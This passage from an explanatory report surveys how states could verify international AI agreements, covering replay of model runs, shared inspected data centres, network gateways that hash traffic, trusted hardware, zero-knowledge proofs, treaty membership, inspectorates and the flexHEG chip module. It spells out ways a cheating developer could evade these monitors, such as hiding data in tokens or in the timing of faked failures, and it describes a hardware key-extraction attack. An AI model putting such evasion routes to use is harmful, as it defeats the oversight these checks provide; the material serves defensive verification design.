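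Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the differences are mostly predictable. Repeated runs of a finished model with the same software, settings and chip model matched in every bit, without special settings that slow the chips down. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. The developer therefore needs to record its setup and, for each step, the number of requests in the batch. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced every bit of calculations from several kinds of Nvidia chip, so inspectors might not need the same hardware as the developer.

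These results are for inference, the use of a model after training. Liu and Sharma also replayed training steps, but on models far smaller than the leading ones. The case for checking large training runs depends on being able to exactly replay a run spread over tens of thousands of chips, which no one has yet demonstrated.

### The two components of the Oxford scheme

The fullest plan for combining these pieces comes from Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group led from the University of Oxford. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they conclude that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their plan requires narrow-purpose verification hardware in each developer's data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

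The verification hardware would sit in the network equipment and produce hashes of the traffic. It would be kept off the AI chip because nobody can properly inspect an advanced chip, which has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. The known ways of mapping them destroy the chip, and testing a sample doesn't help much because nobody can prove that the untested chips are identical. A device that only records traffic can be far simpler. Engineers from both sides could make it together in an older type of factory, or examine it afterwards. Harack and colleagues think that such devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install, while a new feature inside AI chips would take years to reach a meaningful share of the world's supply.

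Both sides would build and guard the shared data centre, presumably in a neutral country, and watch everything that enters or leaves it. They could control its output by encrypting every file with a key from each side, so that neither can read the file alone. The developer would bring the records that match its earlier hashes, and the inspectors would bring their tests. Each side would learn the result and nothing about the other's files.

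A dishonest inspector could write a test whose results leak the developer's secrets, so the developer will want to read the test first. But a developer that has read the test can prepare for it. Harack and colleagues suggest making the system that runs the tests open to both sides while keeping at least some of the test content secret. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to make sure the secret content is harmless.

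The shared data centre would also be a major target for spies. Harack and colleagues note that no civilian AI data centre today is believed to be able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state, and that reaching that standard would take years. Even if the data centre reran only a small sample, a thief could get nearly the finished model from one late snapshot, because every snapshot contains the model's complete weights at that moment.

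Even if its security holds, the scheme cannot check compliance with some rules, because it can apply only tests that software can run on digital records. It also cannot fully check models that use outside tools such as the internet, because a model could use them to send or receive data that the inspectors do not control. As AI agents do more of their work online, this will exclude a growing share of AI use from full checks, though it matters less for training.

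### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and four colleagues, describes six layers of verification that together use several kinds of evidence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance without the others. The paper draws on 18 interviews with experts and covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
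|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | The most detailed view of the work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data between chips and compare it with declared work | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
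| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total work, while trusted computers rerun samples | Can be added to existing chips | Needs trusted computers and solutions to open technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Simple and almost ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistent accounts | Simple, with many precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
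| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | A state may be able to do it alone | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

As in the search for undeclared chips, a cheat has to escape every method in use, so several layers deter better than one. But the layers differ greatly in how well they protect secrets. Network taps and chip logs can feed a computer that releases only a verdict. A whistleblower programme limits who hears the secret, and works best if its questions cover only violations. Intelligence agencies collect whatever they can, so the other layers give a state little privacy if it expects its rival to rely mainly on intelligence.

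In the near term, though, verification would have to rely mainly on the layers that involve people. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on them. Researchers are working on the sensors. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), for example, examines the electric current a chip draws for evidence of what the chip is doing.

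Sensors can also leak secrets. Harack and colleagues report that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can carry data out of a chip even when the chip encrypts its memory, whereas readings averaged over longer periods cannot. Inspectors should therefore use a meter that records only these longer averages, although they will learn less from it about the type of work the chip is doing.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

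In June 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues proposed a more specific design for network taps in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their design places a gateway device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world.

Traffic first passes through an active warden, a component that overwrites the parts of each data packet that the sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, because a developer could use them to encode a message. The warden also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, since the gaps between packets could carry a message too. Another processor then hashes the content and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The inspectors can later pick any hash and require the developer to reproduce the data behind it in a trusted facility.

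The device does not need any processor that both sides trust. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, give each side a copy of what the other side's components send. The developer can see that the inspectors receive only hashes, and the inspectors can see that the warden is working correctly. When the warden needs random numbers, each side commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them, so neither side can choose the outcome.

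So far this is a design supported by calculations. The only test was a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. There is no hardware prototype, so the overhead has not been measured, and Cankaya and colleagues say the setup still needs testing. They argue that it is feasible because the parts already exist. Other engineers have built wardens that run at 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses comparable taps to timestamp trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

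The storage looks affordable as well. For a site with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the inspectors would store at most 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the developer 1,260 petabytes of data. Disks for the developer's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Better data management could cut the amount stored by a factor of a hundred or more.

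Cankaya and colleagues estimate that if reruns tolerate small rounding differences, a cheating developer could still hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token of a model's answers. At a site with 200,000 busy chips, this adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. If reruns had to match exactly, this leak could shrink towards zero, so the design depends heavily on inference being as reproducible as they found. A developer could also fake hardware failures and hide information in their timing, but this would leak only about a kilobit a day, so a terabyte would take millions of years.

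A kilobit is still enough for a short sentence. The gateway is meant to make hidden computation in the data centre useless by trapping the results, but it does not stop the computation itself. That works well against someone who wants to take a secretly trained model elsewhere, but much less well if the model stays put and the developer only needs its answer to one important question. Taps between the chips would help, and Cankaya and colleagues are working on those separately. The gateway also has to be the only way out, so inspectors would need to rule out hidden radio transmitters and signals sent through the power supply.

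### Protected hardware or mathematical proof

Two technologies could let a computer check secret data without showing it to anyone. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that encrypts the data inside and signs a statement of which software it is running. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that lets someone confirm a calculation was correct without seeing the private numbers that went into it.

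| | Trusted execution environment | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Whom one must trust | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and whoever guards the machine | The cryptography and the software that implements it |
| Cost when running a model | 1–3% slower on well-configured Nvidia B200 chips | Up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters |
| Cost when training | 10–13% slower on eight B200s | About 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning step it proves |
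| Cost of checking the result | Small | From under a second to a few seconds |

The figures for protected hardware come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same workloads, including a model with 397 billion parameters, on the same machine with protection on and off. Poorly configured software lost 30 to 40 per cent of its speed, which may explain some of the technology's reputation for being slow. The remaining slowdown in training comes entirely from encrypting the data that chips send each other. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection can withstand an attack.

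Zero-knowledge proofs are improving quickly for inference. Xia and colleagues list a system from the company Attestable that proves the output of a model with 31 billion parameters at 53 tokens a second on a single H100. Proofs of training are much further from being practical. Proving only a sample of the training steps reduces the work, but if proving a step takes 1,000 times as long as running it, proving 0.3 per cent of the steps takes three times as long as the whole training run on the same hardware. The 1,000-fold figure is for a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model, so the multiple for full training may well be higher.

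*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves a property of the finished model instead of proving every training step. The auditor picks some inputs after the developer has committed to the weights, and the proof shows how well the model does on them. The size of the proof does not grow with the length of training. Xia and colleagues report that proving the main operations of one such test took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The method would suit a rule about what a model can do, such as a limit on its loss, but it would not help with a compute threshold, because the proof does not show how much computing produced the weights.

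Zero-knowledge proofs of training also hide less than their name suggests. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that they hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, which is part of the public statement they prove. Many developers care most about keeping that procedure secret.

Neither technology proves that no other calculations were run. A proof can establish that a declared calculation was correct even if nearby chips are running a forbidden one. Inspectors would still need to account for all the chips' time and check for undeclared chips elsewhere.

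### What current chips support

Many proposals describe the H100, the first Nvidia AI chip with a trusted execution environment, but newer hardware protects much more. On the B200, encryption also covers the links between the eight chips in a server. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's latest platform, Vera Rubin, extends encryption to a rack of 72 AI chips, 36 ordinary processors and all the connections between them. Nvidia says the Vera Rubin chips are in full production.

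A site with 100,000 chips would have about 1,400 such racks, and a large training run constantly sends data between them. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they say is harder to protect. The overhead of fully protecting a training run at the largest scale is therefore unknown, but it could easily exceed 13 per cent.

The bigger doubt concerns attackers with physical access to the machine. These environments were designed mainly for customers who rent computers from a cloud company. Under a treaty, the suspect owns the building and can open the server at any time. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment, attached to a server's memory, to extract the keys that Intel processors use to prove what software they are running. The B200 server that Asad and Grunseid tested relies on this kind of Intel technology.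 Someone with the keys can make an unprotected machine look protected. Guards, seals and cameras would make such tampering harder, so the technology needs physical inspection as well.

China would have a further reason for doubt, since Nvidia is an American company that designs the chips and holds the means to certify them. The United States would presumably feel the same about a security feature from Huawei. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem, but they are too slow for training. A shared data centre with simple, jointly inspected equipment carries a risk of spying, but for the next few years it looks more realistic than relying on either technology alone.

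### What remains exposed when the method works

Even with a perfect pass-or-fail system, inspectors learn how many chips the developer has, how it connects them, and when its large runs begin and end. The number of hashes shows how busy its service is. A rival company would pay for that information, although satellite images and investor reports already provide some of it for the largest sites.

Each verdict is a single bit, so 3,200 of them total 400 bytes, far less than a terabyte of weights. But even one bit can reveal something important if the inspectors choose the question. For example, a military might badly want to keep secret whether a model was trained on radar data. The parties therefore need to agree on the questions as well as on the machinery that answers them.

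Hashes are safe only if nobody can guess the data behind them. If each hash covers a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, an inspector can hash every possible token in advance and use the resulting list to read the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover meaningful passages of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend at least ten tokens per message, or one hash for a larger group of messages. The problem is easy to fix, but overlooking it would seriously harm customers by exposing the answers they receive.

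The archive also creates a risk, because hackers, courts and the developer's own government can try to obtain conversations that the developer might otherwise have deleted. To answer later challenges, the developer has to keep everything its models sent out, perhaps for a year or more, and enough of its customers' requests to rerun the work.

Military computing is the most difficult case because its location may also be secret. Harack and colleagues suggest sealing the chips in a shipping container after both sides have inspected it. The owner could then move the container anywhere, while sensors inside kept reporting that nobody had opened it. The researchers warn that an inspector might locate the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and noting when the sensors react. Shielding and less precise sensors might prevent this, but the researchers call the whole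 idea highly speculative.

Finally, these checks protect a developer's secrets only while it keeps passing. An honest developer may fail because of a faulty chip or an unrecorded software update, and it can then clear its name only by revealing more. The two sides would have to negotiate what inspectors may see, much as in managed access, when one already suspects the other of cheating. They could make this less likely by agreeing on the steps beforehand. The first steps would be a larger sample and a rerun on different hardware, and a few named experts would look at the disputed files only if those also failed.

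## Which states take part and who controls the system

The shared data centre in the Oxford plan needs someone to build it, guard it and approve the tests it runs. If one government does all three, other states have little reason to believe the results. Multilateral participation means that several states share this work, but people use the word "multilateral" for three separate things:

- Many states are members.
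- Several states control the decisions, so no government can change the rules alone.
- Any member can check the system for itself, without relying on another state's word.

A regime can have one of these without the others.

| Regime | Members | Who decides | Can a member check for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Two | Both, each with a veto | Yes, until Russia stopped inspections |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly every state | All members, by consensus | No, there are no inspections |
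| Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering | About 40, though some 200 jurisdictions follow its standards | The 40 | Members help to assess one another |
| IAEA | About 180 | Mainly a board of 35 | Mostly not, because inspectors report to the agency and it keeps the details confidential |
| Open Skies Treaty | More than 30 at its height | All members, by consensus | Yes, by flying over other members |

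The Open Skies Treaty comes closest to having all three. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Members may fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, using sensors of an agreed type. The observed country may inspect the aircraft first, or provide one of its own for the visitors to use. These provisions did not protect the treaty from bad relations between its two most important members, and the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

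For AI, the ability of each country to check for itself is probably the hardest of the three to spread widely, because it takes expertise as well as permission. Harack and colleagues designed their shared data centre so that two rivals could both examine it. A country without chip engineers could join the same agreement and vote on its rules, but it would have to borrow another country's experts to examine the data centre.

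### Who has to join

An agreement to limit the most advanced AI needs the United States and China, where the leading developers are. It also needs the few places that make AI chips and the machines for producing them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI supply chain with the nuclear one. Each item on the main international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan therefore matter far more to an AI treaty than the size of their AI industries suggests.

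Taiwan is also a diplomatic problem, because China claims it and would object to it signing as a state. Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA after the agency recognised Beijing in 1971, but the agency's inspectors have continued to check its nuclear sites. Chip inspectors could work under a similar arrangement if Beijing tolerated it.

Countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates host large data centres, some of them for foreign companies. The United States and China could ban their own companies from training models above a size limit anywhere in the world, but inspectors would still need the host country's permission to enter a data centre.

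The list of necessary members will also grow soon after the agreement is signed, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model is falling. A country with a tenth of the required compute today would have enough, without buying another chip, in 25 months at the slow rate in Barnett's estimates and in about seven months at the fast rate.

### The case for starting with two countries

Two governments can usually agree faster than a hundred. The United States and Russia negotiated New START in about a year, although they had an earlier treaty to build on, while the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade. An agreement without the United States and China would achieve little, whoever else signed it. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that hopes for any global approach depend on these two countries, each of which regards the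 other as the problem.

A two-country agreement could also be quite modest. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, uses a test case in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Neither would have to stop or even slow down. The article suggests that both might want this under three conditions:

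- Both expect AI development to continue.
- Neither thinks that a small, temporary lead would turn into a lasting monopoly.
- Reacting to a surprise in an emergency would cost more than a state gains by hiding its own runs.

The second condition is the doubtful one. The article acknowledges that a large enough lead might bring a decisive and durable advantage. A government that believes this will want to keep its biggest training runs secret, so it cannot agree to declare them in advance.

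Washington and Moscow have decades of practice at inspecting each other under nuclear arms treaties, but China has never had such a treaty with the United States. Its experience of foreign inspectors comes mainly from international bodies such as the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Beijing might therefore find an international inspectorate easier to accept than a team of Americans, even in an agreement with only two members. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that the AI safety talks that came out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing are also vulnerable to doubts about each side's intentions and about how much access to give.

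The main objection to a two-country agreement is that it doesn't restrict any other country. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, but China was not a party and built hundreds of missiles in the same range. When the United States left the treaty in 2019, its main complaint was that Russia had cheated, but American officials also objected that the treaty restricted the United States and not China. This problem took three decades to develop. With AI it could develop much sooner, because a third country needs only chips and skilled people, and companies that dislike the limits have a strong incentive to supply both.

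### The case for broad membership, and 13 years of talks on autonomous weapons

Starting with many members would leave companies fewer places to go to escape the rules. Those members would also have more reason to follow the rules, because they would have helped write them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) argues that every state has a stake in how the world governs AI, but that many have no meaningful say at present.

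One objection to including many states is that large groups are slow to agree. The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are a good test of this. In 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start discussing these weapons. Thirteen years later, on 21 November 2026, they agreed to start drafting rules.

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's 128 members, who decide by consensus, did not agree to a mandate for a binding treaty. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for one, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating it. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections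 and argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Under the consensus rule, their opposition was enough to block the mandate. A group of government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 writing a text, and the members will then decide whether it should be binding.

Support outside the convention was even broader. Three weeks earlier, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The group of seven had asked for 25 days of negotiation and a draft treaty in 2027. The committee's chair proposed 15 days a year for two years. A limit on AI training negotiated on such a timetable would be badly out of date by the time it took effect.

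The talks are strong evidence against giving every member a veto, but much weaker evidence against having many members. The consensus rule was much of the reason the talks produced no treaty. If the convention had allowed decisions by two-thirds, 86 votes would have been enough, and the supporters probably had them. But the treaty would have lacked the countries that mattered most. Governments frustrated with the same convention had already negotiated separate bans on landmines and on cluster munitions, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Talks between the United States and Russia alone would have met the same two objections, since both governments opposed a treaty.

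Governments could pursue both routes at once. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to draw up guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and prepare verification measures. Meanwhile, countries with national AI institutes would develop their own guidelines and technical capacity. Trager and colleagues also think a small founding group could help, because the possibility that it will go ahead alone may push a larger group towards agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would build their much stricter agreement around a coalition led by the United States and China.

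It seems most promising for the two powers to settle the limits first, so that other states can then join on terms that are already known. The founders would have to provide for new members in the voting rules, though, or those members will see the system as a cartel.

### Inspectors from the other side or from an agency

Membership affects who does the inspecting. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, compare three older models.

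| | INF Treaty | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Each side inspects the other | International staff | International staff |
| Scale | 30 Americans lived beside one Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah | About 100 inspectors | About 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities |
| Who gets the evidence first | The rival state | The organisation | The agency |

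American inspectors at the Soviet factory in Votkinsk watched every truck that left the gate. No agency could staff every site this way. Posting 30 people at each of the 96 data centres in Epoch AI's database would take 2,880 inspectors, almost 30 times as many as the OPCW has. The IAEA, by contrast, carries out an average of just over two activities per facility each year. That would be far too few for AI if inspectors relied on visits, because a forbidden training run may last only a couple of weeks.

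Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. In treaties with more members, 47.4 per cent of the mechanisms used inspectors from an institution, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties. The number of inspecting relationships helps to explain this difference. If each of *n* members inspects every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1) relationships to organise, so two members have two and 20 members have 380, whereas an agency inspecting 20 members has 20.

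These figures show what negotiators chose, but not whether those choices worked. More than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties did not use institutional inspectors. The case for an agency rests more on the researchers' argument that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

Two other results are more useful for AI. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors from a rival state. Remote monitoring suits data centres, which need to be watched between visits. The researchers also found ten promises not to interfere with another state's satellites and sensors, all in two-party treaties. They suggest putting such a promise into a multilateral AI treaty, which would be new. It would mainly help countries with good satellites, although members could share commercial images with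 the rest.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation with three layers. The first is continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud use patterns, along with data that companies volunteer. The second is on-site inspection, either routinely at the largest facilities or when something looks wrong. The third is an automatic right to a short-notice inspection, triggered by unusual computing activity. They say that members have historically left formal challenge inspections unused when the suspect had a powerful protector, and that an automatic trigger removes this obstacle because no government has to make an accusation. But states would then fight over where to set the trigger, and a powerful state could press for a level that its own sites will never reach.

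Staffing an AI inspectorate would be difficult. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors at the engineers' rates would cost $50 million to $300 million a year, which is little compared with the cost of a large data centre. International civil service pay scales are probably a bigger obstacle than the total cost. The OPCW also requires staff to leave after seven years, and an AI agency with the same rule would lose trained inspectors to the companies it inspects.

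### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would avoid sending foreign inspectors into companies. They propose an International AI Organization that judges countries, much as international bodies already assess how well states oversee aviation, shipping and banks. It would work like this:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards and checks whether each state's laws and regulators meet them.
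2. Each state's own regulator licenses and inspects the companies on its territory.
3. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They may also stop selling them chips.
4. After a transition period, the organisation certifies only states that have written these trade restrictions into their own law.

Under the optional fourth step, a government that keeps trading with an uncertified state loses its own certificate. This addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that each government would like others to bear the cost of imposing them. States normally have to act together to begin enforcement, but under this rule they would have to act together to end it.

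The scheme also protects secrets fairly well, since a developer reveals its methods only to its own government. The organisation could monitor companies for countries with few regulators, which would make joining cheap for them.

The weakness of the plan by Trager and colleagues is that it trusts governments, when the assurance dilemma is about whether governments can be trusted. A foreign assessor can tell whether a state has a competent regulator, but not whether that regulator is quietly helping a secret programme. The plan also excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so it would not cover the programme a rival fears most.

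The import ban is also less practical than it seemed in 2023, when a product with AI in its supply chain could still be considered distinctive. Programmers, designers and accountants now use AI so widely that the ban would cover almost everything an uncertified country sells. Few governments would cut off most of their trade with the United States or China for failing certification, though they might well do so with a small country. Certification therefore looks more useful for bringing in hosts and later entrants, once the two largest powers have an agreement that they verify more directly.

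### What weaker states get for joining

A country with no leading AI developer has little to gain from promising not to build advanced models. It would accept inspections and give up the option of building them later, while the states ahead of it kept their lead. Benefit sharing means giving such countries something in return, usually access to technology.

Nuclear treaties are partly a trade in which states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them in return for help with peaceful nuclear energy. Belfield would likewise have an international AI agency both monitor safeguards and spread the benefits of AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would let states import the most advanced chips only if they complied with the agency's rules. Trager and colleagues would also have their organisation, or a sister body, share safe AI technology.

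Access to chips is a strong incentive for a country that can't make its own. It is a weaker one for China, which is trying hard to become independent of foreign suppliers, and it would weaken for everyone if countries could get chips on a black market without complying. Belfield also warns that the approach would make much less sense if better algorithms reduced the need for huge clusters. The estimates of falling compute requirements support this concern, although countries will still want plenty of chips to run trained models.

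The reward could spread the ability the treaty is meant to limit. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by offering members the use of models that run in monitored data centres. Members would get the medical or scientific benefits without holding the weights, and the supplier could cut off a member that cheated. Cautious governments will dislike the supplier having that power, so members would need some protection against being cut off over an unrelated dispute. The offer also has to be much better than the free open models that already exist.

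### How many signatures a change needs

Shared control can be built into equipment as well as voting rules. The devices that monitor data centres may need occasional software updates, for example when the parties lower the compute threshold, and whoever can send an update controls the system. To prevent any single state from sending one alone, each of *n* parties holds a secret digital signing key, and the devices accept an update only if a quorum, meaning at least *k* of the parties, has signed it.

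If an update needs signatures from *k* of *n* parties, an attacker who wants to force a bad update has to capture *k* of them by pressure, bribery or stealing their keys. Blocking a good update takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, which leaves too few parties to reach *k* signatures. With seven parties and a quorum of five, an attacker has to capture five parties to force an update, and three parties can block one.

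Raising *k* makes capture harder and blocking easier. We can estimate how fast by assuming that each of the seven parties has a 10 per cent chance of being captured and a 20 per cent chance of refusing a sensible update, all independently.

| Quorum (*k* of 7) | Parties needed to force a change | Parties needed to block one | Chance of a forced change | Chance that a sensible update fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
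| 3 | 3 | 5 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.27% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.018% | 15% |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.0006% | 42% |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.00001% | 79% |

On these invented numbers, requiring four or five signatures would be reasonable. Requiring all seven would make a forced change almost impossible, but it would also block most of the updates the regime needs to stay current.

However, states don't act independently. Suppose the seven are the United States with two allies, China with two partners, and one neutral country. With a quorum of four, either camp can impose a change on the other if it wins over the neutral country, which would come under enormous pressure. With a quorum of five, either camp can block any decision, so in practice the United States and China would each have a veto, as they would in a treaty between the two of them.

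More neutral members would help. If each camp had two members and there were three neutral countries, a quorum of five would prevent either camp from blocking a change alone. To overrule one camp, the other would need the support of all three neutral countries. The United States and China may refuse to be overruled even then, in which case the parties could require that the five signatures include both of theirs. The other three signatures would still stop the two countries from agreeing between themselves to loosen a limit that protects everyone.

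The quorum can also vary with the kind of change. The parties might require four signatures to tighten a limit and six to relax it, on the grounds that a limit that is too tight is easier to correct than one that is too loose. A state that is behind would want to examine this rule closely, since a tighter limit can also preserve a rival's lead. A quorum protects only the update process. It does not stop a host government from opening a device and replacing the chip, or seven officials from signing code that none of their experts has understood.

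### Research that both sides can trust

The parties will agree to use equipment only if their own engineers trust it, which is easier if those engineers helped to develop it. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, twelve American, Chinese and European researchers discuss how the two countries might cooperate on verification. The paper starts by turning broad aims into concrete, checkable claims. For example, an inspector can check "this run used less than 10²⁵ operations" but not "develop AI safely".

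The paper divides the ways of checking such claims into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which it treats as complementary. Roughly, auditors and inspectors provide oversight, cryptography can provide proof, and chips, network equipment and power supplies are infrastructure.

In a paper written jointly by people from both countries, Shih and colleagues recommend cooperation and draw on past examples of it, though they are careful not to overstate them. Some of their mechanisms are more mature than others, and they expect that finding arrangements both governments can accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry.

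Bucknall and colleagues examine why rivals share strategic technology. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Later, American and Soviet scientists tested methods of monitoring nuclear explosions together in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped advance arms control negotiations. In both cases, the shared technology was useful to each side even if the other side also gained from it.

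AI safety research does not always have this property. Bucknall and colleagues list the ways in which cooperation could go wrong:

- The research could make AI more capable in general. Training models on human feedback made them safer and also much more useful.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the leader.
- It could expose secrets, for example when researchers test whether a model can help to build a biological weapon.
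- A partner could plant a hidden weakness in something that both sides will use.

They conclude that verification methods and common protocols are among the areas best suited to cooperation. A better way of hashing network traffic does little to improve anyone's models, and engineers can study it without seeing a model. The most important remaining risk for verification equipment is a hidden weakness. The best protection is probably to let each side build its own copy from the shared design and compare the two.

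Joint work can also be slow. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, a fusion project funded jointly by several rival powers, is nine years behind schedule. A smaller effort would be easier to start. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026), a specialist in nuclear weapons, proposes an exchange among verification experts and argues for doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. American and Chinese scientists already coauthor more papers than researchers from any other two countries, so many of the people needed for such an exchange have worked with colleagues from the other side.

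## A chip design meant to meet all four requirements

The most ambitious proposal for equipment that rival states could trust is the flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. This module would sit in a sealed case with an AI chip and check the chip's work against agreed rules. If the parties wanted, it could also block work that breaks the rules. The researcher David Dalrymple had the original idea, and three reports commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency developed it in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and a third report, by Aarne and Petrie, covers international uses. So far flexHEG is a design with a few partial prototypes.

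### The parts and what each one does

A guarantee processor does the checking. It is a small general-purpose processor with a published design, simple enough for outside engineers to inspect. It can be much slower than the AI chip because it only has to recheck samples of the work. Nvidia's Blackwell chips contain 192 similar computing units, and Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be fast enough to repeat the work of one unit.

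The guarantee processor needs data that the chip's owner can't fake. In the preferred version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through an interlock, where the guarantee processor can read the traffic and stop it. Engineers from a rival state would then not need to trust, or even understand, the inside of the AI chip. The most promising place for the interlock is the network card, which connects chips to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security barrier. However, chips in the same server also exchange data over direct links that bypass the network card, and on an H100 these links carry seven times as much data as the route to the wider network. The card could read the AI chip's memory to fill the gap, but those readings are easier to falsify.

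The sealed case protects both processors. If states only want to verify past work, inspectors just need to be able to see whether someone has opened the case. If states also want a guarantee about future work, sensors must detect the intrusion, wipe the secret keys and permanently disable the chip before anyone can bypass the checks.

Manufacturers have put cases like this around cryptographic processors for decades. AI chips are harder to seal, because each can give off 1,200 watts of heat and they often fail. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected stops. Technicians can't repair chips in a case they aren't allowed to open, so a case holding many chips would need spares. Petrie and Aarne also concede that a state could probably defeat the best cases available today. Nobody knows what defeating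 them would cost per chip, which matters a lot if the state has to do it thousands of times.

### A training run from start to finish

Suppose a treaty requires every training run that reaches 10²⁵ operations to pass a safety test before it continues. A developer starts a run on 10,000 H100s, all fitted with the module. The reports describe the steps separately, but together they would work roughly like this:

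1. The developer declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its partners, creates a random session key and encrypts it so that only those partners can read it. All traffic in the run uses these keys, so an undeclared chip can't take part.
2. The chips restart with empty memories and every guarantee processor starts counting its own chip's operations from zero.
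3. When a chip sends results, a log goes with them. It lists every chip whose work contributed and how many operations each has performed. The receiving processor adds new chips to its own log and, for chips already there, keeps the higher number.
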